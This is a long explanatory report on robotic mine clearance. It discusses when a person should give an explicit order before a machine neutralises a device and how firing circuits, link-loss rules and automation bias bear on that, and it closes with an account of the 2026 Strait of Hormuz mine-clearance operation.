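Burning out a munition destroys the explosive with a smaller effect than detonating it, provided the fire doesn't turn into a detonation. *Russian Robot With Laser System Burns Explosives Out of Mines* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Oleg Zaremba, an expert with a Russian inventors' programme. He told the television channel Zvezda that a laser on the Kuryer ground robot can burn out buried munitions from several hundred metres without an explosion. The claim rests on his word, without test data, and is unverified.

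There is also reason to doubt it because soil blocks a laser beam. Zaremba says the laser can burn through ten centimetres of ceramic, which might help with a casing lying in the open but doesn't explain how the beam would reach a buried mine. It is also unclear who aims the laser and gives the command to fire.

The best-documented advance is in the digging that comes before removal. The Japanese start-up IOS developed DMR, a remotely operated robot that uses compressed air to blow soil away from a mine without pressing on the switch. IOS first tried a drill but could not sufficiently reduce the risk of setting the mine off. According to the Government of Japan, the Cambodian Mine Action Centre tested the robot in the field between 2022 and October 2024, and adding one DMR to a clearance team raised the team's performance by 20 per cent.

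The government does not define "performance", but if it means the rate of clearance, a job that used to take 30 days would then take 25. The gain in safety may matter more than the five days saved. Loosening the soil was the worst moment of the job on the farm track, and DMR lets the operator do it from a distance. But a person still walks up afterwards, works out where the mine's switch is and lifts the mine out. The manufacturer of the robot's compressor has donated three units to the HALO Trust in Ukraine.

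### A flail on a programmed path

Software already handles part of a strip machine's work. The Digger automatically keeps its tiller at a set depth while a person steers the machine from within sight of it. The driver of the 40-tonne ScanJack 3500, which Ukraine showed in 2026, still sits in an armoured cab with a joystick (Euromaidan Press, *40-tonne machine and fleet of robots*, 2026). *Remotely Operated Hydrema Flail System* describes a US Air Force project to take the driver out of another flail by using remote control, and the manufacturer GCS's page *Flail (F)* also presents its machine as remotely operated. None of these sources describes a flail that steers itself. Such a flail would not be hard to build, though, since engineers fitted an autopilot to a mine-detecting vehicle more than ten years ago.

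Suppose a supervisor using such a flail marks the corners of the invented field on a map, checks that nobody is inside, sets the depth and presses start. The machine follows its lines with nobody at the controls, and in the third strip a mine explodes under the chains. Nobody ordered the destruction of that mine, so if that is the only test, the flail looks like a fully autonomous weapon against mines.

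But the machine hasn't detected or chosen anything. It would have struck the same spot at the same moment even if the ground had been empty. The supervisor made the only decision, which was to have the flail beat this ground and destroy whatever was in it. Programming the path removes the driver's control over the machine's movements, but it doesn't remove a decision about the mine, because a driver with a joystick doesn't make one either.

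An execution order for each mine would require a detector in front of the flail and a stop at every signal. At the speeds measured in the German test, the Mini MineWolf would need between 6 and 13 hours for the field. A one-minute pause at each of the 510 signals would add eight and a half hours. At all but about ten of them, the supervisor would be approving an attack on scrap. Even then, the flail would hit mines without an order whenever the detector had missed them.

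The main danger is that someone walks into the strip after the supervisor has pressed start. A driver watching the machine might see the person and stop. A position error could also take the flail out of the marked field and onto ground that has not been evacuated. The safeguards against both are a watcher with a stop button, a boundary that the machine cannot cross, and an automatic stop when it loses its position.

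With a small change in its wiring, the flail could cross the field with its chains stopped and start them only when a sensor signalled a mine. Software would then be detecting a device and acting on it. A false alarm or a missed mine would determine what the machine did, and a person could usefully intervene after the signal, before the chains struck. The same holds if an operator sends an ordinary flail back to a spot that a drone has marked.

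An order between detection and neutralisation therefore makes sense only when the team or its machine has found a particular device and is about to act on it. That is the normal situation with destruction in place, disruptors, burning out and removal. When a flail works a whole strip, a person has to give the order before the machine enters the strip, and the order covers the strip and everything in it.

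## The execution order and what a person decides before neutralisation

An execution order is a person's explicit command, given after detection, without which the machine cannot neutralise a device. A person has to give the command, so software at the control station can't give it on someone's behalf. The command has to be explicit, so silence doesn't count. It also has to come after detection, so a commander's permission in the morning to neutralise whatever the machine might find in the afternoon isn't an execution order. Nor is a command that the machine's software normally waits for but could fire the charge without.

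Demolition teams gave such orders long before they had robots. The Defence OME Safety Regulator's *DSA 03.OME Part 3 Volume 4* (2019), a British military code for work with explosives, requires the officer in charge to name one person who gives "the executive order to fire". The officer also controls who holds the firing devices at all times, so that nobody else can set off a charge.

### Five judgements behind one command

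When the supervisor on the farm track gave the order to fire, that short command contained five judgements:

- This is a device.
- This method suits it.
- Nobody is in the danger area.
- The moment fits other activity nearby.
- I answer for the result.

A robot's sensors provide much of the evidence that an object is a device, but that evidence is often weak. In the invented field with ten mines, fewer than 2% of the metal detector's signals came from a mine. A person looking at the same signal may do no better. To be more certain, the team needs a second kind of sensor or someone to uncover the object.

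Whether the method suits the device depends on the device's type, condition and surroundings. A camera can help identify the type once the casing is visible. No sensor described so far shows whether the fuse inside has corroded. A specialist can't see that either, but knows how different types tend to fail and can ask the gas company where its pipes run. This takes training. *IMAS Levels of EOD & IEDD Qualifications* (Prater, 2023) explains the qualification levels that the International Mine Action Standards set for people who dispose of explosive devices.

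The danger area is all the ground that the blast and flying fragments could reach. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* says a team should cordon off and evacuate this area before taking any action against an improvised bomb, because the bomb may go off early. The area therefore has to be clear before the robot's arm comes near the device, and stay clear until the explosion.

GICHD recommends drones for observing a site from all sides, mainly to spot hazards. Their cameras can also show people in the open, but not someone in a cellar or behind a hedge. A sentry can stop someone approaching, such as a cyclist, which a sensor cannot do. The British code requires the officer to have two-way contact with every sentry throughout the work.

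The right time to neutralise a mine depends mostly on other people's plans. A deminer in the next field may be kneeling over a signal, or an ambulance may need the road in five minutes. The Defence OME Safety Regulator requires the officer in charge to notify the authorities and anyone else the work may affect. A machine's sensors can't detect plans, but it could rely on other people's reports if every team nearby entered its plans in a shared system and kept them up to date.

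The person who orders a neutralisation commits to answering for the result, which is separate from being legally liable for it. A sensor cannot make that commitment, though a machine can record who gave the order, when, and what was on the screen. If nobody gave an order, the designer or commander may still answer for having trusted the machine, but nobody has taken responsibility for that particular explosion.

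### A mine thirty metres from a road

Suppose a robot detects an anti-vehicle mine 30 metres from a road in use. The team wants to explode it where it lies, and the robot will set the charge. The road is inside the danger area. Cars pass at 60 kilometres an hour, so a driver who was a kilometre away when someone last checked the road can be level with the mine a minute later.

A person can control the explosion in four ways, or leave it entirely to the machine. The table shows who makes the judgements in each case.

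| Form of order | Is it a device, and does the method suit it? | Is the area clear, and the moment right? | Execution order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per device | A person judges this mine | A person judges just before firing | Yes |
| One for a batch | A person judges every mine on a list | A person judges before the first explosion | Yes |
| Standing order | Software judges, within limits a person set | Software judges, within hours and boundaries a person set | No, because it comes before detection |
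| Veto window | Software judges unless a person objects | Software judges unless a person objects | No, because silence isn't a command |
| None | Software judges | Software judges | No |

When each device needs its own order, two sentries stop the traffic and report by radio that the road is clear. The supervisor looks at the live picture, checks that no other team is at work nearby and gives the order. The mine explodes within seconds. If a sentry notices a walker on a footpath at the last moment, the supervisor waits, and drivers lose a few minutes.

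If the robot has found six mines along the verge, the supervisor can save some work by reviewing the list and approving all six in one batch order. If the robot then needs 25 minutes for each mine, the last one explodes more than two hours after the first. The mines and the method that suits them will not have changed by then, but the road may no longer be clear. The team can keep the road closed throughout or set off the six charges together. It can also treat the batch order as approval of the devices only, and have the supervisor give a separate order to fire each charge once the sentries report that the road is clear.

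A standing order might tell the robot to destroy any anti-vehicle mine in the field until noon. A careful commander would exclude the strip beside the road or close the road until noon. If the commander excluded the strip, the robot would mark this mine and leave it for a person. If the commander forgot about the road, nobody would correct the mistake later. The order also relies on software to identify the type of mine, which worked poorly in the radar test by Vivoli and colleagues. A standing order is better suited to a fenced range with a single known type of munition.

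With a veto window, the robot announces that it will fire in one minute unless the supervisor stops it. Forty seconds later, a car drives round the barrier. The sentry calls the supervisor, who has to hear the call, find the right robot on the screen and press stop within 20 seconds. That may work, but if the supervisor is talking on another radio, the robot fires anyway. A designer could prevent this by making the supervisor hold down a button during the countdown for the robot to fire. The robot would then need a person's explicit and continuous command, which is an execution order rather than a veto.

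If nobody gives an order, the machine has to watch the road in both directions, recognise people as well as cars, and close the road. This is conceivable, since automatic level crossings stop traffic without a person. But level crossings have permanent barriers, and a mine can lie beside a road that has none. People would have to install barriers there first, and one of them could just as well give the order.

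### Separate commands to arm and to fire

The rule that a machine may not fire without an order depends on the wiring that enforces it. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) describes how to build such a rule into unmanned weapons. It applies to explosives and other sources of dangerous energy, so its advice also fits a robot that carries a demolition charge or a disruptor. The guide's designs are optional recommendations.

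Its central idea is to split the order into two commands. The first arms the device by powering the firing circuit so that it can fire, and the second fires it. The operator must give each command with a separate action, and the machine must check that the commands arrived in the right order. This prevents a single mistake, such as an elbow on a button or one corrupted message, from setting off the charge.

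The guide also gives every weapon its own identifier, which both commands must contain. If six charges lie beside six mines, this prevents an order meant for the third from firing the fourth. At least one of the two commands must originate off the vehicle, because otherwise a fault on board could produce the complete sequence.

A clearance team could use the two commands to separate its checks. Before arming the charge, the supervisor would confirm that the object is a device and that the method suits it. Before firing, the supervisor would confirm that the area is clear and the moment is right. The guide doesn't require this division, but it would suit the roadside mine because conditions on the road change from minute to minute.

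The firing circuit should have no power until someone intends to fire. The guide gives the example of a defensive weapon whose radar shows a target that isn't there. If the circuit is already live, the false image can lead to a shot. A clearance robot frequently gives false signals, so it needs this protection even more.

The navigation software should have no access to the trigger, because it is large, changes often and may include trained models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The US Department of Defense therefore recommends separating safety-critical software from the rest, physically and functionally. Its example is a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from the navigation software. For a clearance robot, the firing circuit could have its own small processor and its own receiver, which accepts only the two commands. The navigation software could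 report that the charge is in place, but it would have no wired connection that could set the charge off.

This also makes testing easier. Engineers can check a small program with a few fixed rules much more thoroughly than a neural network, and they don't have to repeat the work whenever someone retrains the detector.

Even with this separation, the software that steers the arm can bump the mine. It can also put the charge in the wrong place or aim a disruptor at the wrong object, and a valid order will then destroy the wrong thing. The supervisor needs a picture of the charge beside the mine before giving the order to fire, preferably from a camera whose image the navigation software can't alter.

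Requiring two commands does not guarantee that a person sends either of them. Under the guide, the "control entity" that sends them can be a human or a program. Human command over firing is preferred, but software can consent instead if an operator has set or checked the criteria beforehand, which amounts to a standing order. The guide also states that AI should not control the firing function. This is compatible with software consent if the program follows fixed, testable rules, but neither provision requires anyone to look at the mine. A buyer who wants an execution order has to specify that at least one of the commands comes from a switch that only a person can operate.

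The guide uses "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which an operator or a program reviews what the machine plans to do. At some checkpoints the machine needs approval to continue, and at others it continues unless someone intervenes. If a maker promises a human checkpoint before firing, the machine may need an execution order to fire, or the operator may only have a veto.

### When the link fails

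Engineers have to decide before the job whether a machine that loses contact with its operator will stop and go into a safe state or continue what it was doing.

The US Department of Defense recommends that the machine enter the safe state and immediately warn the operator on screen if the link unexpectedly stays down for longer than a set time. The machine should distinguish this from a planned loss of contact, such as when it drives through a tunnel. A robot that loses its link can usually go on searching and recording signals as long as it can't fire.

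Which state is safe depends on the situation. The guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state, which meant turning in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote switch to turn off the engine would have been better.

At the road, stopping is safe but inconvenient. Suppose the robot has placed its charge, the sentries have stopped the traffic, and the link fails after the supervisor sends the command to arm. The supervisor can't know whether the command arrived. The guide's rule is to treat a machine as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe, so nobody may walk up to it and the road must stay closed. A timer that cuts power to the firing circuit after two minutes would help, but the supervisor would still want confirmation that it had worked. The closure could easily last an hour.

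The more serious danger is a command that arrives late. Suppose the supervisor orders the robot to fire, the message gets stuck in a relay, and the team gives up and reopens the road. Twenty minutes later the link returns and the robot receives the command. The US Department of Defense therefore suggests limiting how long a command stays valid. A limit of five seconds would allow for the delays of one or two seconds that a bomb-disposal operator reported in the interviews by Louca and colleagues. A car at 60 kilometres an hour travels 83 metres in five seconds, so the sentries have to stop traffic at least that much further out, plus the braking distance.

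A machine that continues after losing its link needs even stricter limits. Under the guide, it should engage only targets that a person has already selected, and each approval should expire after a time that suits the mission. A robot could then finish an approved batch of mines in an empty valley, but at the road, the approval would have to expire before the sentries let traffic back in.

Jamming makes it harder for armies to decide what a robot should do when it loses its link. An enemy with a jammer can halt the clearance if the robot is set to stop, or remove the person from the decision to neutralise if it is set to continue. Humanitarian teams working far from a front line can usually accept a halted robot, so they have little reason to let it continue.

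### Whether the person really checks

Even with perfect wiring, the person may press the button without properly checking the machine's suggestion, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers have studied it extensively at airports, where screeners look for bombs in X-ray images using software that marks suspicious areas. Their task is similar to judging a mine signal, although screeners work indoors and can always have a bag opened.

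Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 realistic images, with 15 seconds per image. Bombs appeared in 64 images, guns in 32 and knives in another 32. The decision support software was designed to find only bombs. It marked 48 of the 64 (75 per cent) and gave 32 incorrect alarms, so 60 per cent of its alarms were correct.

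The researchers varied where the incorrect alarms appeared. One group saw them only on harmless bags. Another saw them only on bags that contained a gun or a knife, with the mark in the wrong part of the image. A third saw both kinds.

The screeners used their own judgement as well as the software. With its help they found 90 to 93 per cent of the bombs, depending on the group, so they must have spotted at least about ten of the 16 bombs it missed. They also accepted far more of the correct alarms than of the incorrect ones. Huegli and colleagues take this as evidence against complacency, and argue that screeners can't become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are right.

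However, marks in the wrong place did cause errors. Screeners in the two groups that saw such marks missed more knives, a difference of about eight per cent. They weren't faster, so they hadn't traded accuracy for speed. They may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the marked area. The effect was fairly small, but almost a quarter of the study's images contained a prohibited item, and the researchers expect more errors in real work, where such items are rare.

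This matters for mine clearance because devices may lie close together. If software draws a box round an anti-vehicle mine, the supervisor may look only at the box and overlook a tripwire at the edge of the picture. The supervisor would then be right about the mine, but the robot would drive into the tripwire on its way there.

When most alarms are false, people tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore them. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, another study of airport screeners, tested 122 of them with software of varying quality. One version gave an alarm on 20 per cent of harmless bags, and only 30 per cent of its alarms were right. Screeners using it ignored about half of the correct alarms on items that were hard to see. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The study recommends giving operators clear instructions on how to respond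 whenever fewer than half of the alarms are right.

In the invented field, only about 15 per cent of the signals come from mines even after a radar recheck, well below that limit. If a supervisor missed buried mines as often as those screeners missed difficult items, nearly five of the 9.5 mines that the detector had found would stay in the ground. Mine clearance differs from airport screening, so that number is only an illustration, but a supervisor who has just looked at 80 nails in a row will find it hard to take the next signal seriously.

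The type of error probably matters too. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that people use an aid less when it gives many false alarms than when it misses many targets, even when the errors look alike. Mine detectors usually have to give many false alarms because a missed mine is so dangerous, so they are the kind of aid that people are inclined to ignore.

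A more accurate detector would make the cry-wolf effect less likely, but might encourage people to approve whatever it marks. People also don't combine their own judgement with good advice as well as they could. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, people searched X-ray images for knives with an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time, but used it less well than was statistically possible. An operator can make this mistake by trusting the aid too much or too little.

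Approving the neutralisation of a tin can on empty ground uses up a charge and some time, but dismissing a mine as a tin can leaves a live mine in ground that people may soon use. When the operator refuses the order, the system should therefore never delete the signal, and it should keep the spot marked until someone has examined it in another way.

### The same picture twice

In most clearance work, a supervisor who looks only at the picture the software analysed can add little. If grass hides half of an object in that picture, it hides that half from both the software and the supervisor, so both are likely to make the same error. The supervisor's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than an independent check.

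The airport results are an exception, since screeners looking at the same images as the software found many of the bombs it had missed. A trained person can recognise a bomb's battery, wires and detonator on an X-ray, but a metal detector's signal shows no such parts, and a buried mine and a piece of scrap can produce much the same signal. Camera pictures of surface munitions fall somewhere in between, and a soldier who knows munitions well could probably correct some of the software's mistakes.

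Screeners also saw every bag, including those without an alarm, but a person who gives execution orders sees only the spots where the machine has signalled. They can reject false alarms but can't find a mine that the detector missed.

A close-up of the mine also doesn't show the road. Someone who has only that picture can judge whether the object is a device, and perhaps whether the method suits it, but not whether a bus is coming. An order based on that picture includes at most two of the five judgements, even if the on-screen form has a box for each.

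The remedy is to give the supervisor different information. Huegli and colleagues recommend that screeners send every bag with an explosives alarm to a second inspection, where staff test it for traces of explosive or open it, rather than judge from the first image whether the alarm is right. The equivalent for a mine would be a radar scan after the metal detector's signal, or a look at the object after an air jet has blown the soil away. For the road, the supervisor needs a wide view from above and a sentry at each end.

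An organisation can also test whether its supervisors are paying attention. Airports insert pictures of prohibited items into the images of real bags and run covert tests, which together raise the share of images with such an item to between two and four per cent. A clearance organisation could add invented signals to the supervisor's queue, some with a person visible in the danger area, on a channel that can't fire anything. At four per cent, a supervisor with 510 real signals would get about 20 test cases. If the supervisor approved several that showed a person in the danger area, the organisation would know that its execution orders gave little protection.

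### Two minutes for each signal

The 510 signals come from the invented field with ten mines. Suppose the supervisor needs two minutes for each signal to look at the sensor data, check the surroundings and speak to the sentries. All 510 would take 17 hours. The radar recheck leaves about 60 signals, which would take about two hours.

Nobody can do this well for 17 hours without rest. European rules require airport screeners to take a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes at the screen. Under that rule, 17 hours of review would need 50 breaks and take more than 25 hours, or over three working days. The 60 signals would take just under three hours.

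A supervisor who worked at the screeners' pace of 15 seconds each would finish all 510 in a little over two hours. Fifteen seconds might be long enough to reject an obvious nail, but it isn't long enough to call two sentries and wait for their answers. An organisation that sets such a pace has in effect dropped the danger-area check from the order.

Seventeen hours is short compared with the 333 or so that a robot as slow as the American, Italian and Ukrainian one needs to search the field. The robot produces one or two signals an hour, which take the supervisor about three minutes in total. In principle, one person could supervise a dozen such robots and still take the breaks, but signals tend to come in clusters, so some robots would have to wait.

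Each piece of scrap that the supervisor correctly rejects saves the team about 25 minutes, so 41 correct rejections out of 500 make up for the 17 hours of review. This holds only if the supervisor has enough information to tell scrap from mines, and every mine rejected by mistake reduces the benefit of the review.

A breach under fire may leave no time for such pauses. The team can still confirm that its own people are out of the lane before the machine starts, and give one order for the whole lane.

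## Sea mines in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In 2026 the US Navy used underwater drones to search the main shipping lane of the Strait of Hormuz for Iranian mines. Before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, about a fifth of the world's oil and gas passed through the strait. Machines searched a far larger area than a minefield on land usually covers, so the operation is a good test of which tasks they can take over and which decisions people still make.

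### How navies hunt sea mines

An uncrewed boat tows a sonar along parallel strips, or an underwater drone carries one. Side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound across the seabed and produces detailed images of the objects there, according to Gulf News. An object that stands up from the bottom casts an acoustic shadow, an area the sound doesn't reach, and the shadow's shape helps tell a cylinder from a rock. A moored mine floats above the seabed on its cable, so an image of the bottom may show only its anchor.

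Analysts or software then sort the objects into those that could be mines and those that couldn't. Navies call this classification, but it is still part of detection, because a "mine-like object" only may be a mine. To identify it, the crew sends down a diver or a vehicle with a camera. If it is a mine, the diver places a charge, or an expendable vehicle carries one to the mine and is destroyed in the explosion.

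In minesweeping, a boat tows gear that cuts mooring cables or imitates a ship, so that mines explode without anyone having found them. In Fortune (2026), Steven Wills, who served on an American minehunting ship, compares minehunting to pulling single weeds on the way across a yard, and sweeping to mowing the grass. Sweeping resembles the flail on land, and an order to sweep covers a stretch of water rather than a particular mine.

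A sweep also has to imitate whatever sets the mine off. The Maritime Executive reports that US officials believed Iran had laid two types of mine, one moored and one that lies on the seabed, and says the moored one detects ships by sound. Shehadi and Harding (2026), in *Small boat fleets ready to overcome mine threats in Strait of Hormuz*, write that magnetic sensors set off what appears to be the same model. Knowing which account is right matters less to a team that hunts mines one by one.

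### Vehicles that carry the charge

Archerfish is a torpedo-shaped vehicle about two metres long that carries an explosive charge. Defense News' *How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz* reports that its maker, BAE Systems, describes it as remotely operated, with a cable that sends video back to the operators. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars and can be used only once. SeaFox, a German design, is also expendable, and an operator guides it through a cable.

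BAE describes only the remote steering and the live video, which lets the operator examine the object before firing. Since a person is already steering the vehicle, a person probably fires the charge, but remote steering doesn't prove that the firing circuit needs a human command.

The cable matters more under water than on land because a vehicle without one depends on a slow acoustic link. If that link failed, the vehicle would have to abort or fire on its own. A navy that wants an execution order for every mine therefore has good reason to use a cable or a diver.

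Bryan Clark, a retired US naval officer at the Hudson Institute think tank, named SeaFox and Archerfish as vehicles suited to clearing mines in the strait, according to Newsit's Greek summary of *Financial Times* reporting. He didn't confirm that the US Navy had used either there.

### From the first mines to the all-clear

The war began on 28 February. In its first days, the commander of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy ordered mines laid in the Traffic Separation Scheme, the internationally recognised shipping lanes through the strait, according to Israeli and US officials cited in Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026). By 13 March, the White House claimed that 30 minelaying vessels had been destroyed, according to Axios' *How Iran mining the Strait of Hormuz could threaten the world* (2026). Slayton (2026), in *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says*, instead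 dates the start of the mining to early April.

Two American destroyers sailed through the strait on 11 April, three days after a ceasefire. In *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described this as "setting conditions" for clearance. By early May, the US was directing merchant ships to a route farther from Iran that the Navy had spent weeks clearing, CBS News reported.

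Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told a congressional committee on 12 May that full-scale clearance was possible only in an "uncontested environment", according to Fabey in *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*. The Navy did not get those conditions, as a June memorandum between the two countries soon collapsed and fighting resumed in July. Small teams nevertheless worked in the strait for four months, mostly at night, and no American casualties are known. This account comes from *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), which relies on the Financial Times.

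On 25 August, President Trump said the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Two days later, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, declared only the recognised shipping lanes clear (Schuler, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). After visiting the strait on 25 October, Cooper said the primary routes remained clear, according to Gulf News.

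Iran kept trying to lay more mines, according to the US military. On 30 August, American forces struck launchers on Larak Island that were about to fire rockets carrying mines into the strait. In late November, an American aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat before it could lay any. JNS's *US forces thwart Iranian mine-laying attempt in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) dates that strike to 29 November, while Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines* dates it to 28 November.

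A lane that was clear in August needs watching and perhaps another search, like a supply road in route clearance. If the Navy kept good sonar images from the first search, its crews can compare them with new ones and examine only the objects that have appeared since.

### Eleven mines or eighty

US allies privately doubted the American declaration that the shipping lanes were free of mines. *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (Harney, 2026) cites people familiar with allied assessments, who thought the Americans had made progress but had not cleared all of an estimated 80 to 150 mines. A person familiar with the US position called those figures outdated. The published numbers differ widely, partly because they count different things.

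| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 | Mines in the strait in March | CBS News |
| At least 20 | Mines in and around the strait by late April | Shehadi and Harding |
| About 80 | Mines in key shipping lanes, as of June | International Maritime Organization, in Stephen N R |
| 80 to 150 | All mines laid by Iran | Allied assessments, in Harney |
| Over 100 | Suspected mines located by underwater drones | US officials, in Axios, 25 August |
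| Over 200 | Mine-like objects swept from the main lane | US officials, in Axios, 28 August |
| 11 | Real mines among those objects | US officials, in Axios, 28 August |

If 11 of the more than 200 objects detected by military sonar were mines, at most 5.5 per cent of the signals came from mines. That is higher than the 1.9 per cent for the metal detector in the invented field, but lower than the figure of about 15 per cent for the same detector with a radar recheck.

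Several things could explain the gap between 11 and 80. The US count covers the main lane, while the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, referred to key lanes in the plural. Some mines may have drifted away, and the US officials said Iran had properly deployed only a few of the 11. Iran may also have laid fewer than it claimed. Analysts told the Financial Times that satellite images gave no clear evidence for some Iranian claims, and the only confirmed sighting the newspaper reported was by a Pakistani survey vessel in May.

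The most worrying explanation is that the sonar missed some mines. Slayton notes that Cooper gave no total for the mines removed. Without that total or a probability of detection, outsiders can't work out how many may remain.

Ship crossings provide some indirect evidence of the risk from mines. CENTCOM said that more than 4,000 commercial vessels had crossed under American protection by the end of November. No authority had confirmed a mine strike, although Iran claimed several. If 4,000 independent crossings had all avoided mines, the risk per crossing would very probably be below one in 1,300. But the crossings weren't independent, because ships follow the same routes. Before the August announcement, the US was also sending ships along a southern lane near Oman rather than the main lane, which Iran had mined.

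The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping, warned on 27 August that drifting or uncharted mines might remain in and near the lanes. It kept its threat level at "severe", and the level was unchanged on 1 December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. The rating reflects more than the progress of mine clearance, as the centre counted 17 tankers struck in November and the latest confirmed incident involved a projectile.

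El Balad's *إجلاء 25 من أفراد طاقم سفينة تجارية ترفع علم بنما* reports that a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guard demanded independent proof of the clearance. Iran benefits from doubt about it, since fear of mines keeps ships away as effectively as mines do. Still, a farmer who uses cleared land routinely gets such proof, when an inspector rechecks a sample of the ground.

### Divers, contractors and drones

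Accounts of who destroyed the mines differ. Cooper credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft. On 25 August Axios reported that the military had hired private companies to remove or detonate the mines, and three days later Axios listed divers, SEALs, surface and underwater drones, and contractors. The accounts could all be true if different teams dealt with different objects, but nobody has published how they divided the work.

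The Financial Times reported that uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched for mines with sonar. Small teams of divers could then set out in inflatable boats, swim to a suspected mine, attach a charge and detonate it. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines. Bill Hamblet, a retired US Navy captain, told the newspaper that a diver usually has to follow up a detection. The Jerusalem Post reported that three American ships normally assigned to mine clearance in the Gulf had been in the Indian and Pacific oceans since at least early June, which is consistent with a small force working from light boats.

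Machines therefore did much of the moving and covering. An underwater drone has to do both with little help because its operator can't steer it by radio, so there is a risk of losing it. *US admits underwater drone loss as Iran claims seizure* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in September the US confirmed the loss of an "older model" autonomous underwater drone, which Iran said it had captured at the entrance to the strait. It is unclear whether that drone was looking for mines.

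Software may also have done some of the detection. In April the Navy awarded the American company Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million for a platform to train and monitor mine-detection software for underwater drones. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) reports the company's claim that it had cut the time needed to train the software on a new type of mine from as much as six months to days.

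Lekhak and colleagues found that detection software is weak on unfamiliar ground, and faster retraining would help with this. But the claim is only about the speed of retraining and doesn't cover the retrained software's accuracy. It is also unclear whether that software ran on the drones in the strait, or whether analysts looked at every sonar image themselves.

Identification is the least documented step, and the meaning of the other numbers depends on how it was done. If divers or cameras examined the 200 objects first, people rejected about 190 of them and destroyed 11 mines. If the contractors removed or blew up everything mine-like, about 19 out of 20 objects they neutralised were harmless. In that case, people would still have given the orders, but would have added little to what the sonar had already indicated.

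None of these accounts describes a machine neutralising a mine without a human order, but they don't prove that a person approved every explosion. A diver who attaches a charge and then detonates it is the clearest case of an execution order, because a person has been to the object and decides after it is detected. The evidence of a human order is weaker for the robotic craft, which a person probably fired by cable, and weakest for the contractors, whose methods are not public.

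Giving a separate order for each object would have taken very little time. The teams dealt with 200 objects in the 136 days from 11 April to 25 August, fewer than two a day on average. At two minutes each, the time assumed for a signal in the invented field, a supervisor would have needed about seven hours in total. Even an hour for each object would have been manageable over that period.

### RFA Lyme Bay waits for the fighting to end

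Britain and France prepared a separate clearance force around RFA Lyme Bay, a British support ship that the Royal Navy converted into a mother ship for uncrewed systems. According to the Royal Navy's *RFA Lyme Bay departs Gibraltar with array of minehunting kit*, the ship carries a 12-metre uncrewed boat called Ariadne and two kinds of underwater drone that survey the seabed. Commander Dan Herridge, who leads one of the units on board, said that sensors use autonomy and AI to detect threats, and specialists from a diving and explosives unit help neutralise them.

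For neutralisation, the ship carries small submersibles of the Defender-Viper type. The Royal Navy's *RFA Lyme Bay arrives in the Middle East* describes them as able to locate, identify and destroy mines. The National's *French warships ‘ready to go now’ for Gulf deployment, says admiral* (2026) describes the British-French system as using remotely operated vehicles to identify and destroy mines after uncrewed boats have found them with sonar. Remote operation suggests that a person is watching when the mine is destroyed, though neither description states who gives the command to fire.

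The ship reached the region after the June memorandum, with more than 270 people on board. Gulf News' *Europe's Navy Eyes Hormuz* reports that in late October the mission was still waiting for hostilities to end. The force had presumably cleared no mines in the strait by then, so its equipment is not evidence of how well machines worked there.

*Mine-Sweeping Drones Don't Eliminate Risks for Clearing Hormuz* (Bloomberg Government, March 2026) explained that uncrewed boats keep their operators out of the minefield, but the ship that controls them has to come within range of Iranian missiles. Better mine-detection software wouldn't let the ship stay farther away, but a longer control range would if the crew could keep the link working.

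### Weeks, six months and the result

Clark presented a war game in April in which uncrewed systems cleared the strait within a few weeks if Iran didn't seriously oppose them. According to Dee (2026), in *UDT 2026*, the game assumed two possible minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres, and a sonar that searched a strip 600 metres wide. Covering one field took 70 passes of about ten hours each.

Two fields would need 140 passes, but Clark's total was 280, presumably because the sonars were to search every strip twice. Those 280 passes would take 2,800 hours of scanning. His force included seven uncrewed boats with towed sonars and 14 underwater drones with their own sonars. If all 21 could scan at the same rate without a break, they would finish in under six days. The seven boats alone would need about 17 days. The rest of the few weeks would be needed for charging batteries, examining objects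 and destroying mines.

The Pentagon was much less optimistic. It told Congress in a classified briefing, leaked to the Washington Post, that clearing the mines could take six months and could begin only when the war ended.

The operation took about four and a half months, if Cooper's claim about the shipping lanes is right. That falls between the two forecasts but is not a good test of either, because Clark assumed a larger force and little opposition, and he counted both minefields, while the Navy claimed to have cleared only the lanes. The Pentagon counted from the end of the war, which was still going on in December.

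The war game suggests that scanning wasn't the main reason the Navy took so long. Even the seven boats could have searched Clark's whole area twice within three weeks. The Iranian threat, the restriction to night work and the visits to individual objects probably caused more of the delay, though the Navy hasn't published how many drones it used or how many hours they searched.

### Why a field is harder than a strait

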